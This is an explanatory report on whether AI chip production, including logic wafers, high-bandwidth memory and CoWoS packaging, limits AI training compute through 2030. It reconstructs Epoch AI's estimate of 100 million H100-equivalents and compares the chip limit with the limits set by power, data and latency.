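# Chip production as a limit on AI training compute through 2030

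## How are AI chips made, and how is their computing power counted?

Developers train large AI models on AI chips, which are processors designed to do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. The total arithmetic used to train one model is its training compute. For the largest models, this total has grown about fourfold a year. In August 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, asked whether this growth could continue until 2030. Six years of growth at that rate would multiply the size of a training run, the continuous computation that produces one model, by about 4,000. Epoch estimated that a training run in 2030 that kept to this trend would use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 5,000 times as many as were used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that Meta released in July 2024.

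A developer can enlarge a training run by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch analysis that attributed about 40% of past growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer runs. Epoch thought it unlikely that any run would exceed a year, because a developer would want to switch to better algorithms before then. Most of the remaining growth therefore has to come from producing more and better chips. Epoch examined chip production alongside electricity, data and delays within the computation. Its central estimate for chips was 100 million "H100-equivalents" available for training, a unit based on the H100 chip that Nvidia announced in 2022.

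### From wafer to finished chip

An H100 consists of a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and several stacks of memory, joined in a package. Nvidia designs the logic die, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes it. TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask and etches away the material the pattern leaves uncovered. It repeats this layer by layer, over hundreds of steps, until the transistors and their wiring are complete. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A saw then cuts the finished wafer into dies, each a complete circuit.

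TSMC makes about 90% of the world's leading-edge wafers, meaning those of its 5 nm and 3 nm process families. The H100 is made with a process in the 5 nm family that TSMC calls 4N. Its die is very large for a single circuit, measuring 814 mm² and holding 80 billion transistors, according to Nvidia (2022). A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², so it could hold at most 86 such dies even if no space were wasted at its curved edge. Epoch AI puts the share of leading-edge dies that pass testing, called the yield, at 50 to 85%. Yield falls as dies get bigger because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect, and a single defect can spoil it. However, the full H100 circuit has 144 processing blocks and the product uses at most 132 of them, so Nvidia can still use a die with a few faulty blocks.

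An AI chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from separate suppliers. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Each HBM stack consists of memory dies connected vertically through the silicon. Training constantly moves a model's numbers between memory and the arithmetic circuits, which sit idle when data arrives late. The H100 has five stacks, which together hold 80 gigabytes and can move about 3 terabytes a second. Newer chips need much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than three and a half times as much as the H100, so the number of chips alone is a poor guide to how much memory the industry needs. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

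TSMC assembles the parts using a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), which it has had in production since 2012. It mounts the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with very dense wiring, and attaches the interposer to a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. The industry also counts CoWoS capacity in wafers, but these are wafers of interposers. An H100 interposer needs room for the 814 mm² logic die and six memory positions of about 121 mm² each (one stays unused), or about 1,540 mm² in all. One packaging wafer therefore serves roughly half as many chips as one logic wafer, before losses, so the two kinds of wafer should not be added together.

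These steps take months. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. The HBM must also be ready at least 8 weeks ahead, in time for packaging. Epoch's fuller methodology uses about 10 weeks for the die, with a range of 8 to 14, counted from when the wafer is finished. Testing and cutting the wafer then takes one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more. Based on the 16-week figure, the chips that customers received during 2025 used logic wafers made from roughly September 2024 to August 2025.

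No chip can ship without all three inputs, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that TSMC could make 5 million good dies in a year and package 3 million chips, while the memory companies could supply stacks for only 2 million. Output would be 2 million. (In 2025 the short inputs were in fact memory and packaging, with logic wafers to spare.) A failure at the packaging stage is also costly, because it destroys the die and the memory already attached. Epoch's model allows for this when it converts chips into wafers:

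logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

With round figures of 60 dies per wafer, a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 97%, each wafer gives about 41 finished chips, so a million chips take about 24,500 wafers.

Adding capacity takes longer than making a chip. According to Epoch, packaging was hard to expand quickly in 2024 because a new plant needs complex equipment from many vendors and staff with specialised training. Strong demand still helped capacity grow. Epoch later estimated that TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Memory companies could expand HBM production faster by switching capacity from ordinary memory, and much of the HBM growth in 2024 came from this. But makers of phones, cars and game consoles buy memory from the same three companies, and AI demand drove up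 the prices they paid in 2025.

### From chips to training compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single multiplication or addition. This report uses FLOP to measure an amount of computation, such as the total used to train a model, and FLOP/s to measure speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. Other sources sometimes write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, which are easy to confuse.

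Chips do not reach their peak speed in practice. They lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves: the operations that the model mathematically requires, divided by those that the chips could have performed at full speed in the same time. The training compute that a set of chips can deliver is then

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

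Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case, because Meta published unusually full details. The run used about 16,000 H100s and lasted 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. Each H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the number format that Meta used, and utilisation was about 40%:

16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 6.2 million ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Meta's own figure, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This total can also be calculated without any information about the hardware. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). Llama had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and multiplying these together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. Two independent methods give nearly the same total, which is some reassurance that the formula is sound.

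Utilisation is the least certain term in the calculation. Meta measured 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 and 38% in a later stage that used very long texts. Going by the speeds per chip that Meta reported, doubling the number of chips made training about 1.86 times as fast. Training also lost time to stoppages. Meta's log of interruptions includes 148 from faulty processors and 72 from faults in HBM. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's model card, gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model. Dividing 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by what the chips could have done at peak speed in those hours gives a utilisation of about 35%. The hours may include later training stages that the FLOP figure leaves out, so the true figure probably lies between 35% and the conventional 40%.

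### Number precision and the H100-equivalent

The peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s applies only at 16-bit precision, meaning that the chip uses 16 bits for each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. Nvidia lists the H100's exact peaks as 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and 1,979 trillion at 8-bit. Using the 8-bit peak in the Llama calculation, with utilisation still at 40%, would give 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the true figure. Precision also affects forecasts, because Epoch expected training to move to 8-bit numbers by 2030. Such a move doubles the FLOP from each chip without any extra wafers, but developers can hardly repeat it many times because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

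Nvidia's specification tables list each ordinary, "dense" speed beside a figure twice as high for calculations with "sparsity", a technique that exploits a regular pattern of zeros in the data. The H100's table from 2022 therefore shows 2,000 trillion operations a second in two places, as the dense 8-bit speed and as the sparse 16-bit speed.

AI chips differ in speed, so adding up their computing power requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, uses the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch divides a chip's peak dense speed at 8-bit precision by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66. The choice of 8 bits makes little difference to these ratios, since most chips speed up by similar factors as precision falls, but it greatly affects the result when H100e are converted back into FLOP.

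Computing power in H100e can rise much faster than the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e because the newer chips were faster.

H100e compares chips by their specifications on paper, but real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips, so a given number of H100e will not do every job equally well. Epoch has tried to measure this effect for running AI agents, as opposed to training models, using an index that includes memory and communication. The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100e is still the most practical unit for forecasting training compute because it fits directly into the formula.

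### Output, stock and share

Two million H100e of TPUs in one quarter is a measure of output, the new chips added over a period. The world stock is all the chips in existence at a given date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100e, counting all the chips that the largest designers had sold. The two are easy to confuse when both grow quickly. Epoch finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If output kept growing at that pace indefinitely, the latest year's chips would make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold, and the latest two years' about 84%. With slower growth, a year's output would be a smaller share of the stock, and confusing the two would cause a larger error in a forecast.

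Chips also take time to enter use after they are sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes in its model for OpenAI that 1.5 to 6 months pass between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre. Adding the 16 weeks between logic die and shipment gives a total of about five to ten months from die to first use. A training run that starts in January 2030 would therefore depend on logic dies made in about July 2029 or earlier.

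No single developer has the whole stock. The same model gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100e for the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, when Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million. Developers also need chips to serve users and try out new ideas, so they don't put all their chips into one training run. In its 2024 estimate, Epoch assumed that one company might hold 10 to 40% of the world's AI chips and use about 80% of them for training. The Llama run used at most about 16,000 of the 24,000 H100s in the Meta cluster where it ran.

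## How did Epoch AI arrive at 100 million H100-equivalents?

Epoch AI published the estimate in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024). It projected the yearly output of AI chips up to 2030, added up this output to get the world stock, estimated what fraction of the stock the largest training run could use, and converted that number of chips into FLOP. Epoch AI gave each input a probability distribution fitted to a low, a middle and a high guess, so the model produces central figures and 80% intervals, which are ranges that Epoch AI thought each had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

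### Growth in chip output

Epoch based its model on Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells). It expected other companies' AI chips to face the same constraints, since they depend on the same few suppliers. Major technology companies had received about 650,000 H100s by the end of 2023, and analysts expected Nvidia to ship another 1.5 to 2 million in 2024.

Epoch tied growth after that to packaging and memory. TSMC could process 14,000 to 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month in December 2023 and was projected to reach 33,000 to 35,000 by the end of 2024. In May 2024, TSMC announced plans to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% a year (AnandTech, 2024). Epoch interpreted the plan as running through 2026. Starting from 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 60% annual growth would give about 87,000 a month by the end of 2026.

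HBM production was forecast to grow at a similar rate. Suppliers had already sold nearly all their output until 2026. Epoch expected HBM volume to double or triple between 2023 and 2024, though suppliers cannot keep increasing output indefinitely by converting ordinary memory lines. For the longer term, SK Hynix projected 60% annual growth in demand, probably measured in revenue, and an analyst firm projected 45% annual growth in production volume from 2023 to 2028.

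Epoch also looked at what chip companies expected to sell. TSMC forecast that demand for AI servers would grow by 50% a year for five years. Some of that growth would come from higher prices, so Epoch put growth in the number of GPUs at about 35%, although its rule of thumb, subtracting the yearly rise in TSMC's operating margin (about 5 percentage points), would give 45%. AMD, a rival of Nvidia, expected 70% growth for data-centre chips through 2027, which Epoch converted to about 60% in units. TSMC has since raised its forecast slightly, to growth in the mid-to-high 50s per cent a year from 2024 to 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

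Epoch projected that GPU production would grow by 30 to 100% a year. It also assumed that chips would get 44% faster each year, which would make a 2030 chip about nine times as fast as one from 2024. Combining these rates risks some double counting, because the production range applies to dies of a fixed size, and chips can get faster when designers put more dies into each package. Any part of the 44% that comes from extra dies is already included in the growth of die output.

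### Why Epoch did not expect wafers to bind

Epoch estimated that at the start of 2024 TSMC was making about 130,000 wafers a month in its 5 nm family and 50,000 in its 3 nm family, or 2.2 million a year combined. It assumed a wafer yields 28 good H100 dies, so two million H100s would take about 71,000 wafers, less than 5% of a year's 5 nm output. That yield is a conservative assumption. At the 41 chips per wafer used in the earlier worked example, the share would be about 3%.

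TSMC's total wafer capacity grew by only 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, while its capital spending grew by 15% a year. If spending grew by 50% a year, the same ratio would imply capacity growth of 27%. For leading-edge wafers, Epoch assumed growth of 5 to 20% a year, and it expected about a fifth of the wafers made by 2030 to go to data-centre GPUs. Epoch's model caps GPU production at what the total wafer supply allows, but Epoch reported that this cap made no significant difference by 2030.

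A rough check supports this for moderate growth. If chip output grew by 50% a year from 2 million in 2024, it would reach about 23 million in 2030 and require 0.8 million wafers, at 28 chips per wafer. TSMC's wafer supply would by then have grown from 2.2 million a year to between 3.0 and 6.6 million. At 100% growth, however, 128 million chips would require 4.6 million wafers, and GPUs could take most or all of the supply. Wafer supply could therefore limit production near the top of Epoch's range, even if it doesn't affect the middle.

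Later evidence is mixed. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI. But *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, September 2026) reported that TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm capacity was in short supply, as was its packaging. Newer AI chips such as Google's TPUv7 use 3 nm wafers, so one process can be in short supply even when AI chips use a small share of all leading-edge wafers. According to *TSMC Sees 70% Annual Growth in 2nm Chip Capacity Through 2028*, TSMC told customers in 2026 that it expected 3 nm capacity to grow by about 25% a year between 2022 and 2027. The company also projected an 11-fold rise in demand for AI accelerator wafers from 2022 to 2026, or about 82% a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*.

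### The share available to one training run

To estimate how much of the world stock one training run could get, Epoch compared companies' holdings at the start of 2024. It put the total at 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Google had the most, with 400,000 to 1.4 million, largely in its own TPUs. Meta and Microsoft each had between 150,000 and 600,000. Google's share was about 33%, with a range of 20 to 50%.

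Epoch made this comparison at 16-bit precision, but its current figures use 8-bit, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The choice can change how many H100-equivalents a particular chip counts as. In the 2024 report, a planned Amazon cluster of 100,000 Trainium2 chips counted as 66,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision or 33,000 at 8-bit.

The largest run can use about 26% of the stock, or one third of the 80% allocated to training, with a range of 16 to 40%.

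The 80% rests on an argument about how to reach a given level of performance with the least total compute. A developer can improve a model's performance by using more compute to train it or more compute each time it answers a user, which is called inference. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times as much training compute lets it cut inference compute tenfold with no loss of quality, it can use 10 units on each and reduce the total from 101 to 20. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that if multiplying training compute by 10^β allows a lab to divide inference compute by 10^α, total compute is lowest when training gets a fraction α/(α + β) of it. This fraction is one half when α and β are equal, and two thirds when α is twice β.

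Epoch raised training's share of compute from a half to 80% by accounting for growth between generations of models. Suppose that serving a generation takes as much compute as training it did, and that each generation takes four times as much compute to train as the last. While a lab uses four units of compute to train its 2030 model, it uses one unit to serve its 2029 model, so training gets 80% of the total. The argument assumes that developers can still trade compute between training and inference at much larger scales. Epoch acknowledged that the known methods for doing this could run out, and that developers can't foresee demand perfectly.

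Epoch assumed that a run would last 2 to 9 months, with shorter runs if hardware and algorithms kept improving quickly.

### Rebuilding the median by hand

The calculation below is a reconstruction with single values, and not Epoch's simulation. It starts with 2 million H100e made in 2024. The number of chips grows by 50% a year and their speed by 44%, so output in H100e grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.44 = 2.16 a year. Adding up the seven years from 2024 to 2030 gives

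world stock = 2 million × (2.16⁷ − 1) ÷ (2.16 − 1) ≈ 380 million H100e

and 26% of this is about 100 million. At the H100's 8-bit speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with 40% utilisation and a run of 130 days (11.2 million seconds), the training compute is

100 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 11.2 million ≈ 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Both results match Epoch's medians. The 130 days is close to the geometric mean of Epoch's range of 2 to 9 months. Epoch also estimated that the world stock could perform between 2 × 10³⁰ and 4 × 10³¹ FLOP in a year. 380 million H100e at 40% utilisation would perform about 10³¹ FLOP.

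Repeating the calculation with the ends of Epoch's growth range shows how sensitive it is.

| Yearly growth in number of chips | World stock, end of 2030 (million H100e) | One run's 26% (million H100e) | Training compute in 130 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 182 | 47 | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| 50% | 377 | 98 | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| 100% | 1,747 | 454 | 4 × 10³⁰ |

Varying only the growth rate of the number of chips changes the result almost tenfold, because growth compounds over six years. Varying the training run's share from 16 to 40%, with growth fixed at 50%, changes the result only from 60 to 151 million.

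The 50% growth rate was chosen because it reproduces the median, and other reasonable values do not. Growth of 60%, TSMC's plan for packaging, gives 137 million. The starting figure is also rough, since it counts H100s but leaves out Google's TPUs and other chips made in 2024. Chips made before 2024 would add less than 1% to the stock in 2030.

Timing matters more, because the 380 million includes every chip made up to the end of 2030. A run starting in January 2030 could use only the stock from the end of 2029, about 173 million H100e. The run's 26% share would be 45 million, enough for 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 130 days. Delays in installing the chips would reduce this further.

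### Two meanings of "100 million"

Epoch's median of 100 million H100-equivalents is the number of chips available to one training run in 2030, after allowing for competing developers and for chips that serve users. The world stock would be nearly four times as large. The arithmetic confirms this. If 100 million were the whole stock, one run would get 26 million and would need about 500 days to reach 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, far longer than the 9 months that Epoch allowed.

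The same report also uses "100M" for a different quantity, which may explain the confusion. Epoch calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size that the historical trend implies for 2030, would need about 16 million H100e for six months, which it rounded up to almost 20 million. If one lab could obtain at most 20% of total production, global manufacturing capacity would have to reach about 100 million H100e. This figure is what the whole industry would have to produce, while the median forecast is what a single run could have. That forecast is well above the 20 million H100e the run would need, so Epoch thought that chip production would allow the trend to continue.

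### The range and the upper case

Epoch's 80% interval for the chips available to one run is 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents, corresponding to 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The FLOP range is wider, spanning a factor of 50 rather than 20, because run length is also uncertain.

The model also assumes a positive correlation of 0.5 between the length of a training run and growth in GPU production. Epoch's reason was that developers would train for longer if chips were scarce. But scarcity means slow growth, so this reason implies a negative correlation, and the sign looks wrong. A positive correlation pairs long runs with fast growth, which widens the range of FLOP. If the sign is an error, it would affect the ends of the interval much more than the median.

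Epoch also considered an upper case in which TSMC devoted all its capacity at 5 nm and below to GPUs from 2024 until 2030. The largest training run could then reach 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. This is ten times the main forecast at the low end but only four times at the high end, where GPUs would already be using a large part of the wafer supply. Packaging and HBM production would have to keep pace, and phone and computer makers would lose their supply of the most advanced chips. Epoch left this case out of its main forecast but did not rule out GPUs coming to dominate these processes. Apple alone took about 90% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2023, and Nvidia's profit margins might let it outbid other customers.

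### How well do the assumptions hold up?

Epoch AI's 33% estimate of the share that one lab can obtain now looks too high, at least for the near future. It was based on all of Google's chips, but Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, does not control all of them. Epoch AI later estimated that Google owned about 25% of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google DeepMind probably used slightly less than half of that, because Google also rents chips to customers and runs other services. The same analysis puts OpenAI's share of the chips in operation at the end of 2025 at 10 to 15%, so the leading lab was near the bottom of the 10 to 40% range that Epoch had allowed.

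The training allocation also looks too high. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, so R&D took about 60%. R&D also includes experiments, synthetic data production and models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs for released models took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese developers.

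These percentages exaggerate the gap because they cover a whole year. If the number of chips stayed constant, a run that used every R&D chip for 130 days would account for only about 36% of the year's R&D compute. OpenAI's 9.6% is thus equivalent to using roughly a quarter of its R&D chips for 130 days. Denain and Wu also measured spending rather than FLOP. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

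If the leading lab has 12% of the world stock of chips and uses half of them for one run, the run gets 6% of the stock rather than 26%. With 380 million H100e in the world, that is about 23 million, enough for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 130 days. This is still as large as the trend requires, but without the wide margin in Epoch's median.

However, Epoch was estimating what a developer could do, and current practice is weaker evidence about that. A lab could postpone experiments, put most of its chips into one run and use them for inference afterwards, but it is less clear that it would want to. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch expected the next flagship model to reverse the decline.

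The leading labs' shares may also rise. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world stock tripled. As a simple illustration, Epoch AI supposed that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world stock and their computing power continues to grow a third faster than that stock. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. An even split would then give each around 40%, more than the 33% Epoch assumed. After that, neither could grow much faster than total chip production.

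The assumption of steady growth in packaging has been more accurate so far. A TSMC executive said in 2026 that CoWoS capacity had nearly doubled in each of the past three years, according to TrendForce, a rate near the top of Epoch's range. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES expected TSMC's capacity to grow by only 26% in 2026, to 88,000 wafers a month, but by September 2026 the estimate for the end of the year was 130,000, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). Demand still exceeded supply. In July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight", as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*.

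Growth will probably slow. AsiaAI.FYI reports that TSMC plans to reach 260,000 wafers a month by 2028, double the 2026 level, which means growth of about 41% a year. If that pace continued to the end of 2030, capacity would be about 520,000 wafers a month, 14 times the level at the end of 2024. If growth instead fell to 20% a year after 2028, capacity would be 10 times the 2024 level, compared with 11 times on the central path of constant 50% growth. Because capacity expanded so rapidly up to 2026, growth could slow considerably before capacity fell much below the central path.

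The number of wafers packaged is an imperfect measure of the number of chips, though, because packages are getting larger. TSMC expects to start producing a CoWoS package with room for 20 HBM stacks in 2028 and one with room for 24 in 2029, according to Focus Taiwan. The 2028 package has an area of 14 reticles (a reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 mm²). That is nearly eight times the area of the H100's interposer, and a 300 mm wafer could hold at most five such packages. Packaging capacity could keep growing by 50% a year while the number of chips grew much more slowly, and the total in H100e would depend on how much computing power designers fit into each package.

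## Which limit would a growing training run meet first?

A developer with enough chips still needs electricity to run them, data to train on and a way to keep the chips synchronized. In 2024, Epoch AI separately estimated how large a training run each of these would allow in 2030. The table gives its 80% intervals, with power in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts.

| Limit | Supply expected in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
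|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Up to nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

### Where the other ranges come from

The campus range runs from Amazon's contract for 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to a 5 GW site that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning. A large aluminium smelter uses about 1 GW. A developer can get more power by splitting a run across sites, as Google did for its Gemini Ultra model. For a run split across sites, Epoch AI projected that the power available to US data centres of all kinds would grow 15% a year, from roughly 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. It expected non-AI uses to grow from 37 to 60 GW, leaving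 30 GW for AI. One run could use 26% of that, the same share as for chips, or about 8 GW. The amount left for AI in 2030 is very sensitive to the growth rate, ranging from about 11 GW at 10% a year to about 60 GW at 20%.

Epoch put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens and thought that images and video might triple the supply of training data. Chinchilla scaling, a common rule of thumb, says that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is then 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens, so a fiftyfold uncertainty about tokens becomes about 3,000-fold in FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, which is more than all the text on the indexed web but well inside Epoch's range. Epoch left out synthetic data, which AI models generate, but estimated that producing enough for a run would roughly double the compute required.

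Latency limits the size of a training run because some steps have to happen in order. The chips process one batch of data, update the model and start on the next, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in sequence. Extra chips cannot reduce the time per layer below a minimum, which Epoch put at roughly 300 to 400 microseconds for very large clusters. Bigger batches mean fewer steps, but past a certain size, increasing them further helps little. Even the low end of the range for the largest run that latency would allow is 15 times the size of the run that the historical trend implies for 2030.

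Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. This figure is the logarithmic midpoint of the range for distributed power and is below the chip median of 9 × 10²⁹, so a growing run would meet the power limit first and the chip limit second. The data range starts lower than the chip range, but Epoch treated data as the most uncertain limit, not the tightest.

### The gap between power and chips

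An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. Servers and networking roughly double this and cooling adds another 20%, so Epoch AI used 1,700 watts per H100. It expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, which reduces the figure to 425 watts per H100e:

100 million H100e × 425 watts ≈ 42 GW

8 GW ÷ 425 watts ≈ 19 million H100e

In 130 days at 40% utilisation, 19 million H100e would perform 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to Epoch's headline figure. The median chip supply is about five times what the central power supply could run, and running all those chips would take almost as much power as the top of the power range. The figure of 425 watts per H100e assumes the newest chips. If the run used a representative mix of chips from the stock reconstructed in the previous section, each H100e would need about 30% more power.

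Epoch assumed that one lab would control 26% of both the chip supply and the power supply, so changing that share does not change the ratio between the two limits. If the share is 6%, as current practice suggests, chips would allow 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP but power only about 4 × 10²⁸. Part of the gap arises because the chip estimate covers the world and the power estimate only the United States. But a world stock of 380 million H100e would need about 160 GW, and data centres abroad could hardly provide the roughly 130 GW beyond Epoch's 30 GW. The two median estimates are therefore inconsistent. Nvidia's customers would not keep buying chips that they could not plug in, so either power has to grow faster than Epoch assumed or chip output has to grow more slowly.

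Epoch did not assess whether anyone would pay for such a run, but it priced the hardware at about $200 billion. That figure assumes 30 million H100e running for three months. At Epoch's growth rates for performance and price, this would be about 3.4 million chips from 2030 at a little over $50,000 each. A run twice as long would need half as many chips.

### Chips become the tighter limit

Power has since grown faster than Epoch's central estimate. In a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel said that US data centres would add roughly 20 GW that year. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres and chip factories. He counts only the power that reaches the servers, so cooling would bring the total to about 24 GW. Epoch had expected US data centres to add 50 GW in six years. If AI data centres added 24 GW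 every year from 2026 to 2030, 26% of the new capacity alone would run about 73 million H100e, and the power and chip limits would be nearly the same. This is one firm's forecast, and some of the 20 GW may serve uses other than AI, but the difference from Epoch's figure is large.

Buyers also report that they lack chips. C.C. Wei of TSMC said on an earnings call that he had asked cloud companies about power. They told him that they had planned for it five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Customers who want more wafers have a reason to say so. Wei himself said in June 2026 that demand had outstripped TSMC's supply, according to Lisa Wang's *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026). Google's choice of chips is better evidence. According to Patel, Google installs large numbers of Nvidia GPUs in its data centres because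 it cannot get enough of its own TPUs made, even though TPUs would serve it better.

The shortage has also moved from one part of the chip to another. Epoch AI estimates that packaging and memory were in short supply in 2025, while the main AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Epoch calculated the designers' share of each input by multiplying estimated chip sales by the materials in each chip, then comparing the totals with world supply (about 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers and 600,000 CoWoS packaging wafers). It measured high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, not volume. Most AI chips sold in 2025 used TSMC's 5 nm family.

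That changed in 2026, when Nvidia's new Rubin chips and Amazon's Trainium3 joined Google's TPUs on the 3 nm family, which TSMC calls N3. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) forecast that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares include the processors and networking chips that surround AI chips in a data centre, so they overstate the contrast with Epoch's 12%. Still, phones and PCs had been the main users of N3, and the forecast leaves them at most 14% of output in 2027. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their 437,000 N3 wafers for 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, but phone makers would have far fewer wafers to give up by 2027.

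TSMC cannot quickly add N3 capacity because it lacks cleanroom space, the dust-free halls that house chipmaking machines. Its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, about two years into the AI boom. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years. They thought packaging was becoming less of a constraint, partly because other companies can do some of it, but Wei still described it as tight four months later.

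### Memory

AI chips use far more memory wafers than logic wafers. Patel estimated that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 memory wafers. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI chips needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, according to Chiam and colleagues, and the ratio approaches four with HBM4, the generation in Rubin. Newer chips also carry more HBM. Rubin has 50% more than its predecessor, Blackwell, and the planned Rubin Ultra would have about four times as much as Rubin.

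Designers cannot easily use ordinary memory instead of HBM, because the processor's arithmetic circuits would spend most of their time waiting for data. Memory connects along the edge of the processor die, where space is short. By Patel's figures, one HBM4 stack uses about 13 mm of edge and delivers 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DDR5 memory would deliver at most about 0.13 terabytes a second in the same space.

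Weaker sales of phones and PCs would free some memory capacity for HBM. If consumer shipments fell by 25%, the freed wafers could supply 20 to 27% of the HBM that the industry needed in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculated nearly 80%, but they counted bits of ordinary memory, and the same wafers would hold only a third or a quarter as many bits of HBM. Their base case was a smaller fall of 10 to 15%. Memory companies also have less reason to switch to HBM than they did in 2024, because ordinary memory has become about as profitable.

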